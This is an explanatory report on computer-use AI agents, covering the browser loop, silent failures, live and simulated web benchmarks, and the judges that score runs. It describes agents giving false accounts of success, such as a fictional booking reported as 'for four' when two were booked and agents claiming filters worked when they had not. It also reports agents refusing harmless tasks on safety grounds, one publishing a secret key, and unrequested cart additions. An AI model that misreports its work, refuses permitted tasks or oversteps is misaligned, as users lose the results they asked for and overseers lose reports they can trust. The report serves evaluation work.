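# Computer-use agents on real websites: how reliably they finish multistep tasks, how they get sidetracked, and whether their logs match what happened

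## How an agent operates a website and what gets recorded

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through a graphical interface by reading the screen, clicking, typing and scrolling, much as a person does. A user gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as "renew my parking permit", and the agent works through the website until it completes the task or stops without finishing. The agent combines a language model that can also read images with ordinary software called the harness. The harness passes the model a view of the page, carries out the actions the model selects and stores the record. A run is one attempt at one task, from start to stop.

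Such an agent needs only the screen that people use, so it can work in applications that nobody built for automation. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* presents this as the selling point. Anyone who gives the agent a task wants to know whether it did the task and whether the record it left can be trusted on that point.

The first public products were Anthropic's computer use for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025. The guide *OpenAI Computer Use* (2026) dates Operator's underlying model, the Computer-Using Agent, to the same month. As of late 2026, OpenAI offers computer use through ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists online forms, customer records and calendars among the chores it can take over. Anthropic has moved computer use out of beta and added a separate tool for tasks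 that stay inside web pages. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can also work in a user's Chrome browser. Google has Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, released in 2025, and Microsoft offers the weights of Fara1.5, a family of small models, for free.

### The loop

These products work in much the same way. The harness sends the model the user's instruction and a list of actions it may request. The model replies with a request, such as to take a screenshot, left-click at pixel (512, 742) or type some text. The harness turns the request into real mouse or keyboard input in a browser, which may or may not change the page, and sends back a result. The model reads the result and either requests another action or replies with only text, which ends the run. A cap on the number of rounds stops a model that never finishes. The sample code in Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, allows ten rounds,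 and a sample from OpenAI allows twenty.

The model never operates the browser directly; it writes requests, and other software, called the harness, carries them out. OpenAI's interface marks a request "completed" when the model finishes writing it, before the harness acts on it. Someone reading a stored record could easily think "completed" meant that the action had been performed.

The action results returned to the model often contain little information. A screenshot request returns an image, but according to Anthropic, a short text such as "OK" is enough for a click. That text confirms that the harness delivered the click, but not that the page responded. The model receives an error only if the harness detects one, such as coordinates outside the display.

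Current tools also let the model request several actions in one turn, which saves time and money. If it requests a click, some typing and then a screenshot, it decides what to type before it can see where the click landed. Anthropic tells developers to run these actions in order and stop at the first failure, but this only helps when the failure raises an error. OpenAI recommends that GPT-6 Astra write short scripts, which can each combine many actions with loops and conditions.

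Microsoft's Fara1.5 takes one action at a time. According to *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the model receives a screenshot of the page, writes a short "thought" about what the page shows and what to do next, and then issues the action. Its input keeps all earlier thoughts and actions for the rest of the run, but only the three most recent screenshots.

### What the model sees of the page

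At each step, the model receives an observation of the page: a screenshot, a text description of the page's elements, or both. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a review of 87 agents, defines this formally. At time *t* the computer is in a state *s<sub>t</sub>*, which covers everything happening on it (for a website, we would add the servers behind the page). The agent receives only a partial view, *o<sub>t</sub>*, and picks an action *a<sub>t</sub>* based on that view and the user's instruction. A run is then the sequence (*o*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>0</sub>), (*o*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>) and so on, which may not include the part of the state the user cares about.

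A screenshot resembles what a person sees and works for almost any application, but it leaves out anything outside the visible part of the page or inside a closed menu. Some dropdown menus open outside the area that the browser captures. The model then appears to be failing when the menu it needs is missing from the screenshot, according to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026). Shrinking the image removes detail: a 16-pixel checkbox on a 4K display becomes roughly 5 pixels after scaling to 1280 by 720. If the harness then fails to scale the model's coordinates back up, every click lands off target in the same direction. Real pages also change between actions, but Sager and colleagues found that most agents assume they don't and capture the screen only after an action.

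Text descriptions come from the page's code or from its accessibility tree, an outline that browsers build for screen readers. In a snapshot from Playwright, a browser-automation library, a button appears as `button "Submit" [ref=e12]`, and the agent clicks it by specifying e12 instead of screen coordinates. The reference still works if the layout shifts. The text can also include items hidden in a collapsed menu, and it often takes less computation to process than an image.

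The tree leaves out the page's visual layout and what the pictures show. According to Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, drawn graphics, embedded video and frames from other sites often have no useful entry in it either. Its contents also depend on how developers coded the site. Two buttons that look identical may have quite different code, and a form field may lack a descriptive label. The harness then trims the text. By default, Anthropic's tool reads only the elements currently in view and stops at 50,000 characters.

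Neither kind of observation includes what the browser sent to the site or what the site saved. Anthropic's browser tool can list network requests, but this function is off by default. This is partly because some browser setups cannot supply the data and partly because the list exposes the model to more content that the page controls. Even when the function is on, each entry gives a request's address, status and timing, but not the contents of the form.

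### A table for four on Friday

These gaps can combine. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for four at a restaurant on Friday at 7 pm. The harness sends the agent screenshots and accepts several actions per turn.

1. The agent opens the restaurant's website and takes a screenshot of the home page.
2. It clicks "Reservations". A form appears with a date, a time and a party size, which starts at 2.
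3. It opens the calendar and clicks Friday. The page starts to fetch the free tables for that day.
4. In one turn it opens the party-size menu, clicks "4", scrolls down to the times and takes a screenshot. The page is still loading when the click on "4" arrives, so the menu closes and the field stays at 2. The harness returns "OK" for the click. The screenshot shows the times, with the party size now out of view above them.
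5. It clicks 7 pm.
6. It types the user's name and phone number.
7. It clicks "Confirm booking".
8. A page appears with the words "Thank you, see you on Friday at 7 pm". The agent writes its final message and stops.

Step 4 contains a silent failure, which is an action that has no effect, or the wrong one, and raises no error. The failure causes damage at step 7. It comes from an ordinary timing problem. Anthropic's documentation warns that some applications need time to respond, so its sample code waits half a second after a click.

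| | Step 7 | Where a trace of it may survive |
|---|---|---|
| What the model intended | Submit a booking for four, Friday, 7 pm | The model's notes or reasoning, if the harness keeps them |
| The action issued | Left click at (640, 702) | The harness's list of actions |
| What the browser did | Pressed the button and sent the form with a party size of 2 | A captured network request, if it includes the form's contents |
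| What the restaurant's system stored | One reservation, Friday, 7 pm, two guests | The restaurant's database; perhaps a confirmation email |
| What the agent told the user | "Your table for four is booked for Friday at 7 pm." | The final message |

The click at (640, 702) is recorded in the action log, the harness's list of the actions the agent issued, whether or not they had any effect. That entry is true, but it shows only that the agent issued the click. The sentence about a table for four is a self-report, the agent's own account of what it did. Self-reports can also be notes the agent writes between steps. This one is false, and the run is a false success, meaning that the agent reported completing a task it did not complete. Only an outside record can show that the restaurant expects two people. An outside record is evidence kept by something other than the agent, such as the restaurant's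 database, the captured request or a confirmation email.

The recorded run (the stored sequence of observations and actions) contains no image of the party-size field after step 3, so a person could replay all of it and find nothing wrong. More screenshots of the same kind would not help. A text description might have shown the mistake, provided the site built its menu from standard parts and the harness retrieved off-screen elements.

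### Entries written before the effect

The false sentence can arise without any intent to deceive, because the agent may describe an action before it happens. Fara1.5 writes its thought first, and the browser acts afterwards. In Anthropic's example of a model's reply, the line "I'll open the web browser to find a picture of a cat" also comes before the click. If a product builds its visible list of steps from such lines, step 4 of the restaurant run would appear as "Set party size to 4", which reads like a completed action although it was written as a plan.

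A log entry that includes a result may still not show whether the action worked. Anthropic's sample logging function records the action, its parameters and a result, but the result is whatever the harness's click routine returned. The sample routine returns "clicked at" and the coordinates without checking the page. The log of a hotel search that Awadallah and colleagues print in full has the same limit. Its 16 entries include four identical clicks at (767, 357), each with the note "advance calendar". If one of these clicks had failed to register, the log would look the same, and only the screenshots could show which month was displayed.

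An early mistake of this kind can also persist. If a harness keeps every thought but only three screenshots, the words "set party size to four" would still be in the model's input when it writes the final message at step 8, and none of the screenshots would contradict them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes assumes its actions succeeded without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after each step and judge whether the step worked. This would probably have let the agent correct the booking if it had checked before scrolling, but it adds steps and can verify only what the screenshot shows.

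The record may not include what the agent intended, because the Claude models that support the current tool omit their reasoning text by default. Developers who want a summary of the reasoning have to request it.

A more reliable remedy is to check the result independently of the agent's account. OpenAI advises developers to do this rather than rely on the final answer alone. In one of its examples, a model fills in a form for a visitor badge, and the surrounding script reports success only if the page then shows "Badge ready: Mira". OpenAI also supplies a practice reservation site whose program checks the saved fields, a check the restaurant run lacked. Awadallah and colleagues built some of their training websites themselves, so they can also check the site's database. They copy it before and after a run, compute which rows differ, and have a language model judge whether the difference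 is the one the task called for. For the restaurant run, that comparison would show one new row with a party size of two. But on a live site the database belongs to the restaurant, and the user may have only a confirmation email, which might not give the number of guests.

### Why a wrong step may be final

The owner of a practice site can reset it after every run. On a live site, pressing the browser's back button doesn't cancel a reservation the agent has already made. Some mistakes are easy to fix, since the user can call the restaurant, though the larger tables may be gone by then. A sent message or a nonrefundable ticket is harder to undo. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) lists such irreversible side effects among the main ways agents differ from earlier AI systems, and the interface it describes asks for the user's approval before high-stakes actions.

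Awadallah and colleagues call the steps at which an agent should pause and consult the user *critical points*. The need to pause depends on whether the user has authorised the irreversible action, fully specified the task, and supplied the personal details it requires. Microsoft's earlier model, Fara-7B, learned never to go past a critical point, while Fara1.5 learned to ask and then proceed. OpenAI's advice treats typing sensitive information into a form as transmitting it, even before anyone presses a button. Where the model can request several actions at once, Anthropic wants the approval check to run before each action, because a single turn can complete a purchase or booking.

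Approval also has a weakness, as the restaurant case shows. Before step 7, the agent would have asked for permission to book a table for four, and the user would have said yes.

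## Completion tests on live websites and on copies of them

A benchmark for computer-use agents is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether each run succeeded. The agent can work on a live website or on a copy that the benchmark's designers build and host themselves. On a live website, the agent encounters whatever a user would, but the site's owner can change the page at any time and keeps the database private. With a copy, the designers can look up what the site stored and reset it after each run.

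### Short tasks on live sites

In early 2025, developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a live test that covers only 15 websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, doubted that these scores meant much. They wrote a deliberately simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there, without doing anything else on the site. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

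Xue and colleagues' own test, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 websites. Each of the 83 easy tasks takes a person at most five steps, and each of the 74 hard ones takes at least eleven. The simple search agent solved 22% of a sample of these tasks, but only 3% of the hard ones. For the main experiment, Xue and colleagues started each agent on the right website and told it not to use Google Search. At least two people labelled every run using the task description, the agent's actions and the screenshots, and a third person settled disagreements.

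OpenAI's Operator scored highest, at 61%. Apart from Operator and Claude Computer Use 3.7, the newer agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. These results are now out of date. By April 2026, the leading models were close to saturating short tasks on single sites, according to *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026).

Tasks on live websites also go out of date. Xue and colleagues drew many of their tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection. They first checked 650 of its tasks and found that 47% no longer worked or had an outdated stored solution. They have promised to replace expired tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. This keeps the test usable, but scores from different years may be based on somewhat different tasks. They also left out websites with strong protection against automated visitors. Users may need agents to work on such sites, so the scores probably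 overstate slightly how reliable agents are in practice.

### One agent, several scores

The same company's agent can score very differently on the same benchmark. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (October 2025) lists results from the benchmarks' official leaderboards alongside measurements by Browserbase, a company that hosts browsers for agents.

| Test and agent | Official leaderboard | Browserbase's measurement |
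|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 65.7% |
| Online-Mind2Web, OpenAI's agent | 61.3% | 44.3% |
| WebVoyager, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 88.9% | 79.9% |
| WebVoyager, OpenAI's agent | 87.0% | 61.0% |

On Online-Mind2Web, Gemini leads OpenAI's agent by 8 points in one column and by 21 in the other. The gaps differ partly because the 61.3% score is for Operator, the finished product, while Browserbase tested the model through OpenAI's developer interface, with a different harness. The websites may also have changed between the two tests. Google DeepMind published a separate document on its methods, *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025), because such scores are sensitive to the agent's environment and system instructions.

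A score therefore describes a model in one harness at one time, and it's safer to compare agents that the same tester ran in the same way. Even then, a newer model can score lower than its predecessor. In Browserbase's runs on Online-Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.0% and Sonnet 4 scored 61.0%. Perhaps the newer model suited that harness less well, or the difference was partly luck.

### Long errands across several sites

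Odysseys, by Jang and colleagues, has 200 longer tasks that start from a Google search page and lead across several live websites. In one, the agent has to compare a Tesla lease in Los Angeles with a trailer from Craigslist and a rental from Zillow. In another, it plans a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a real game at each, and writes it up in an online document.

Of the 200 tasks, 90 come from real browsing. The researchers recruited 248 people in the US and the UK to label stretches of their own Chrome history. These people labelled 2,380 stretches, and the researchers kept 696 after filtering. Most were short, so GPT-5.4 combined related ones into longer tasks. The researchers wrote another 30 tasks from their own queries. GPT-5.4 generated the other 80 from examples written by people, and human reviewers then filtered those tasks. When filtering the browsing records,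 the researchers also considered whether a task needed a login, so the set leans towards finding and comparing things, with less of the booking and ordering that changes a user's account.

Each task has a rubric, a list of separately checkable requirements. There are about six per task, and a language model judges each one separately from the screenshots and actions. Five of the eight models scored as follows:

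| Model | Tasks with every requirement met | Requirements met, on average | Steps per task | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 68.9% | 81.3 | 1.06% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.5% | 55.4% | 64.4 | 1.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.0% | 49.8% | 80.4 | 0.79% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 13.5% | 42.6% | 78.3 | 0.75% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.5% | 38.4% | 41.7 | 1.12% |

Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the tasks but met an average of 68.9% of the requirements, because only the second measure gives partial credit. An agent that meets five of a task's six requirements scores zero for completion and 83% for requirements met.

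Opus 4.6 met every requirement in many tasks but fell far short in many others. It completed 89 of the 200 tasks, so to average 68.9%, it must have met about 44% of the requirements in the other 111. If it had missed requirements at random, with the same 68.9% chance of meeting each one, it would have met all six in only about 11% of tasks (0.689<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.11). The actual rate was four times as high, which shows that the misses were clustered. The average therefore doesn't mean that most runs need only a small correction.

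Jang and colleagues also measure efficiency by dividing the rubric score by the number of steps. A run that met every requirement in 50 steps would score 2%. GPT-5.4 had the best average, at 1.15%. The researchers seem to average the ratio over tasks, since dividing Opus 4.6's score of 68.9 by its 81.3 steps gives only 0.85. The measure penalises an agent that takes many steps to succeed, but it can also reward one that gives up early. GPT-5.4-mini scores higher on efficiency than Opus 4.6, though it completed only about a quarter as many tasks.

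### Catching the order before it leaves

None of this tells us whether an agent can be trusted to place an order. Testers can't let agents buy hundreds of real products, and a judge who sees only screenshots might miss a wrong quantity in the form. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawBench*, deal with both problems by intercepting the order itself. When a user presses "Place order", the browser sends the website a network request that contains the details of the order. ClawBench lets the agent work on the real site up to that moment and then stops the request:

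1. Before the test, a person carries out the task and identifies the request that would make it final, including its address and the fields it must contain.
2. The agent works on the live website in a Chrome browser, while software monitors the outgoing traffic. Page loads, searches and logins go through as usual.
3. When the agent triggers the final request, the software saves its contents and blocks it before it reaches the website.
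4. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares the saved request and the recorded run with the person's run, and decides whether the agent passed.

In the restaurant example, the saved request would show a party size of 2, so the run should fail regardless of what the agent wrote in its final message. A model still judges the run, and it agreed with human reviewers on 93% of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85% of GPT-5.4's.

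A captured request shows what the browser sent, but the website never receives it, so the test can't show whether the site would have accepted the order or stored it correctly. The method also works only for tasks that a single request completes. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that required a government ID, a code sent to a phone or a payment they couldn't safely intercept. When people carried out all 153 tasks, the software blocked the final request every time and never blocked ordinary navigation.

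The 153 tasks cover 144 websites and include purchases, appointments and job applications. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in the same harness, OpenClaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the most tasks (33.3%), followed by Qwen 3.5 (26.1%) and GLM-5 (24.2%). GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. All eight models failed on the same 68 tasks, and no task was solved by all eight. Success was not closely related to price, which was $0.64 per task for GLM-5 and $7.51 for Sonnet 4.6.

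GPT-5.4 did worse than Sonnet 4.6 on ClawBench but slightly better on Odysseys. Jang and colleagues used each developer's recommended settings, so the harness may explain some of this difference. But GPT-5.4 also stopped early on ClawBench. It ended 85 of its 153 runs by exiting and averaged only 13 browser requests per task, against 42 for Qwen 3.5. Six of the eight models had many failed runs that reached the final confirmation step and went no further. Some agents refused harmless tasks on safety grounds.

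ClawBench counts a run that stops before pressing the final button as a failure, which is reasonable if the user asked for a finished order. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both advise developers to have the agent ask for approval before such a step, so some of these agents may have stopped where a developer would want them to. The score doesn't distinguish between an agent that can't fill in the form and one that fills it in but doesn't submit it, and a developer would need to know which happened.

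Zhang and colleagues also found that many failed runs got stuck in repeated attempts to get past systems that block automated visitors. Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 browser requests in its successful runs and 120 in its failed ones. GLM-5 reached the 30-minute time limit in 69 runs. A live test should include these obstacles because a user would meet them too. But they make it hard to compare models fairly, since a site may show different layouts to different visitors or change between runs. Live runs are also expensive, which limited how often Zhang and colleagues could repeat them.

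### Copies with databases that testers can read

A copy removes most of this variation. *REAL*, a benchmark by Caples, Draguns and colleagues, uses what its subtitle calls "deterministic simulations of real websites". In a deterministic simulation, the same actions from the same starting point always have the same result, so a difference between two runs must come from the agent. Zhang and colleagues list REAL among the tests on live websites, evidently by mistake.

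*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) uses a larger set of copies, with 31 self-hosted websites that include an email service, a bank and a visa application portal. It combines these with ordinary desktop programs. The benchmark avoids live sites because their layouts change, they block bots, and nobody can recreate an account's history. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

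In one task, the agent submits an expense claim. It has to read the company's guide, find receipts in the user's email, match them with bank charges and take the employee's details from an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should do. On a live service, it would be hard for the designers to make such an email arrive at the right moment in every run. If documents contradict each other, the agent can ask a simulated user, which is a language model with a limited set of facts.

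Scoring uses about 27 checkpoints per task, which compare the final state of the files and websites with what the task required. Checks by a language model contribute only 11.5% of the total score. The rest comes from direct checks on what the agent left behind, so a false final message earns no points by itself. Testers can also inspect a copy of a website for damage not covered by the task description. In one run, an agent put a project on the code-hosting site GitLab as instructed, but published a secret key along with it.

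Direct checks can be wrong too. In an example from XLANG Lab, a task asks for the shortest walking route, but a program that checks only the places along the way would also accept a driving route. To find such gaps, two people worked through each task, and the designers searched recorded runs and wrote tests for ways to earn points without completing the task. They also looked for correct answers that the program would reject.

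The copies also lack the bot protection and mid-year redesigns that agents can face on live websites. The benchmark measures clicking and typing less than its name suggests, because agents can also write code or edit files. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on such work. It would not have comparable access to the files behind a restaurant's website.

The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks in full. Its partial score, the average share of checkpoint credit it earned, was 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks and had a partial score of 49.5%. Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the older benchmark, whose typical task takes a person about two minutes. On the new benchmark, each Opus 4.8 run cost about $72 in model fees, or roughly $350 per completed task.

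The gap between full and partial scores has the same cause as on Odysseys, but it is wider because each task has more checkpoints to miss. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take longer than 163 minutes. The harness also affected scores here. When Opus 4.8 could request only one action per turn, its full score fell to 18.5% and its partial score to 49.3%.

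### The leading models in late 2026

Scores have risen quickly since June. In September, OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the offline subset, the tasks that work without internet access. OpenAI's simulation estimated that the model took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%. The table below adds later and independent results, most of them from a list that Steel.dev maintains. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 are Anthropic's, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

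| Model | Tasks completed in full | Partial score | Who ran it, and on what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab, June release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, August release |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not listed | 69.2% | Google, offline subset, best of three runs |
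| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 72.6% | OpenAI, offline subset |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55% | 89% | Anthropic, OSWorld 2.1 |

The scores in this table are not comparable enough to rank the models. OpenAI and Google tested on the offline subset, where Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%, so Astra leads Opus 5 by about two points and Argon leads it by about three. Even these margins are uncertain, because OpenAI reports the best result at any level of reasoning effort and Google reports the best of three runs. Fable 5.1's scores come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. OpenAI left them out of its own comparison because Anthropic had changed some tasks and the grading.

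Fable 5.2's score comes from a newer version of the benchmark. The best earlier Claude model scored 87% on that version and completed 53% of tasks in full, and Fable 5.2 improved both figures by two points. The much larger difference between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in the table may be due more to the change of version than to the model. By Anthropic's own count, its strongest public model still leaves 45% of these tasks unfinished.

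How capable a model looks can also depend on which score is reported. Steel.dev ranks models by partial score. The research group Epoch AI charts the share of tasks completed in full, which for Opus 4.8 is less than half its partial score. Someone who wants an expense claim submitted would probably care more about the share completed in full, while a developer checking whether a new model has improved can learn more from the partial score.

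As of late November 2026, Steel.dev listed no OSWorld 2.0 result for GPT-6.2 Astra or for the later Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Neon. OpenAI advertises better computer use in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so GPT-6.2 Astra may well score higher than the result listed for GPT-6 Astra.

The results from live websites are older. Odysseys and ClawBench tested models from the spring of 2026 or earlier, such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and today's models would very likely score higher on both. It is hard to infer how much higher from OSWorld 2.0, because progress on a copy of a website doesn't show whether an agent can now get past a live site's bot protection or will press the last button when it should.

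## How a run is judged a success or a failure

Every score in the previous section depends on a judge that decides whether a run succeeded. The judge can be a script that checks the final state, a language model that reads the recorded run, or a person. When scripts err, they mostly fail runs that succeeded. Language models have more often passed runs that failed, although some recent ones err the other way. Researchers measure both against people, who also overlook details and disagree with one another on between a tenth and a fifth of runs.

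### Three kinds of judge on the same runs

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the three on 1,302 recorded runs from five benchmarks, using agents built on four models. Six experts on web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning and labelled each run a success or a failure. A second expert also labelled one agent's runs on WebArena, a benchmark of six self-hosted websites, and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

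Of the runs that the benchmarks' own scripts passed, 83.8% had really succeeded, a measure called precision. But the scripts passed only 55.9% of the runs that really succeeded, a measure called sensitivity or recall. In one task, the user asks which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the script accepted only the bare name and marked the run as a failure.

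None of the twelve model judges reached 70% precision. The best had 69.8%, with a sensitivity of 83.1%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed had failed. These opposite errors produce very different scores for the same agents on WebArena:

| Agent's model | People | GPT-4o as judge | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
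| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The errors also change the ranking. People put GPT-4o nine points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, while both automatic judges put Qwen2.5-VL first.

### Why the agent's own account inflates scores

Several of the model judges' mistakes came from accepting the agent's false claims. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened a product in the first row and wrote that it had found the right one, and a judge without screenshots accepted this. In another, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then stated that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its reasoning and passed the run.

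WebVoyager's own judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final message but not the list of actions. Xue and colleagues found that invented claims in final messages were a main reason the judge marked failed runs as successes. They suspect this helped inflate the benchmark's early scores.

Relying on the agent's final message inflates scores because agents report completion in both true and false successes. The judge can't distinguish the two from the message, so giving it weight will pass more of both. An agent that admits failure gives the judge no such reason to pass the run, so trusting the message raises scores far more often than it lowers them.

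Better instructions may not fix this. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested five judge models on agents that use software tools, mostly without a graphical interface.

No combination of judge model and prompt in this 2026 paper separated false successes from true ones well. The best score was 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and giving one judge the full task specification left its score almost unchanged. The judges treated long, complex sequences of actions as evidence of completion, even when none of the actions had changed anything.

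WebJudge, Xue and colleagues' own judge, lists the task's key requirements, rates each screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5, and decides from the most relevant screenshots and the full list of actions. It does not use the agent's final message. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, it agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge using the same model. On the runs that Lù and colleagues had collected, it reached 82.0% precision, where earlier judges had not exceeded 70%. But it was stricter than people, giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet a success rate of 33.3% on WebArena, where people gave it 55.1%.

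A judge that ignores the final message also can't detect when an agent fails to report an answer. Many tasks require answering a question, and an agent can find the answer on the page without ever giving it to the user.

### One verdict or one for each requirement

A judge can give one verdict on a whole run or check each requirement separately. Jang and colleagues compared these methods on 120 of Claude Opus 4.6's runs on Odysseys, using WebJudge for the single verdicts and Odysseys' own rubric for the separate checks. Under the rubric, a run passed only if it met every requirement.

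They measured agreement with people by Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*)

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of runs on which two judges agree, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share on which they would agree if each passed runs at random at its own overall pass rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

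The single verdict agreed with human judgments on 75.2% of runs. Chance would have produced about 50% agreement, so the verdict's kappa was 0.508, roughly half the distance from chance to perfect agreement. The per-requirement method agreed with human judgments on 92.6% of runs, for a kappa of 0.849.

Part of this gap arises because the people who labelled the runs also went requirement by requirement, using the same rubric, while WebJudge had to work out the requirements for itself. Still, the single verdict made Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini look closer than the rubric did. On the full benchmark, it gave Opus 4.6 37.0% instead of 44.5%, and GPT-5.4-mini 15.5% instead of 10.5%.

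### The Universal Verifier

A rubric is only as good as its items and the evidence for each one. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a judge that they designed around both problems, the Universal Verifier. It works through a run as follows:

1. A language model writes the rubric from the task description alone, before it sees the run. A further call checks whether the criteria depend on one another.
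2. The model scores the rubric using only the text of the agent's actions.
3. It rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion and keeps the few best for each.
4. It extracts what those screenshots show. It also drops any criterion whose condition never arose, such as "if organic blueberries are unavailable, buy ordinary ones".
5. It scores the rubric again with the screenshots. Where they contradict the agent's account, the screenshots prevail. A difference between the two scores may reveal an invented claim.
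6. It looks for side effects that the user didn't ask for. In one run, the user wanted to compare shipping options, and the agent put the product in the cart.
7. It gives a process score for how well the agent worked, and a separate yes-or-no verdict on whether the user got the result.

The order of the first two steps matters. In early versions, a single model call both wrote the rubric and scored the run against it, and the model tended to write criteria that the agent had already met. Other rubrics included demands that the user never made. For example, one task asked the agent to find a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. An older rubric also required ticket information and links, so a run scored 5 points out of 9 and failed. Without those items, the same run scored 5 out of 6 and passed. Better rubrics accounted for roughly half of the verifier's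 gains in agreement with people.

In the restaurant example from the first section, the agent's click on "4" would probably earn the point for party size when the model scores the actions alone. The screenshots show only 2 in that field, so the second pass should not award the point.

The process score is the number of points earned divided by the number available. If the restaurant has no free tables and the agent reports this clearly, it can earn a full process score even though the outcome counts as a failure. With separate scores, a developer can tell whether the agent or the website caused the failure. A check of the final state can't show this because it ignores how the agent got there, as *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out.

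If a run stops before pressing the last button, the verifier counts it as a success unless the user has given permission to submit. ClawBench counts it as a failure either way.

All this takes many model calls. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65.

### Fewer false passes, but many missed successes

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier's verdicts with human labels on two sets of runs by Microsoft's Fara-7B. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and Browserbase annotators labelled 106 on Online-Mind2Web. The table gives each judge's false-positive rate (the share of failed runs it passed) and the share of real successes it missed.

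| Judge and underlying model | False-positive rate, 140 runs | Successes missed, 140 runs | False-positive rate, 106 runs | Successes missed, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

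The paper's main comparison puts the Universal Verifier's false-positive rate near zero, against at least 45% for WebVoyager's judge and at least 22% for WebJudge when those two judges use their original models. Switching them to GPT-5.2 lowered their rates sharply, but they then missed many more successes. The Universal Verifier is also strict, missing about a third of successes.

Its 1% is probably optimistic too, because the designer used the same 140 runs to improve the verifier over 32 experiments. The 8% comes from a fairer but not entirely independent test.

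The Browserbase annotators judged each run twice, once before and once after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. They changed 16.6% of their outcome labels, and 31 of the 34 changes went from success to failure. Some of these changes were clearly corrections. In one task, the user wanted the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the right filters, and an annotator was inclined to trust the result until they read in the verifier's reasons that the same list included a cheaper car.

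But the error rates in the table rely on labels that annotators gave after reading the verifier's reasons. Measured against their first labels, the verifier missed 62% of the successes. Its kappa with people was 0.39, while two annotators had a kappa of 0.57 with each other. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree among themselves, but on these runs that holds only after people have read its reasons. Annotators probably changed their labels both because they had learned to spot real errors and because they deferred to a confident explanation.

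Other evidence also suggests that people are lenient. One of the team's experts rechecked 30 runs that Lù and colleagues' annotators had marked as successes, and rejected 8. The expert used the team's own definition of success, so some of the eight rejections may reflect a different definition rather than an oversight by the annotators.

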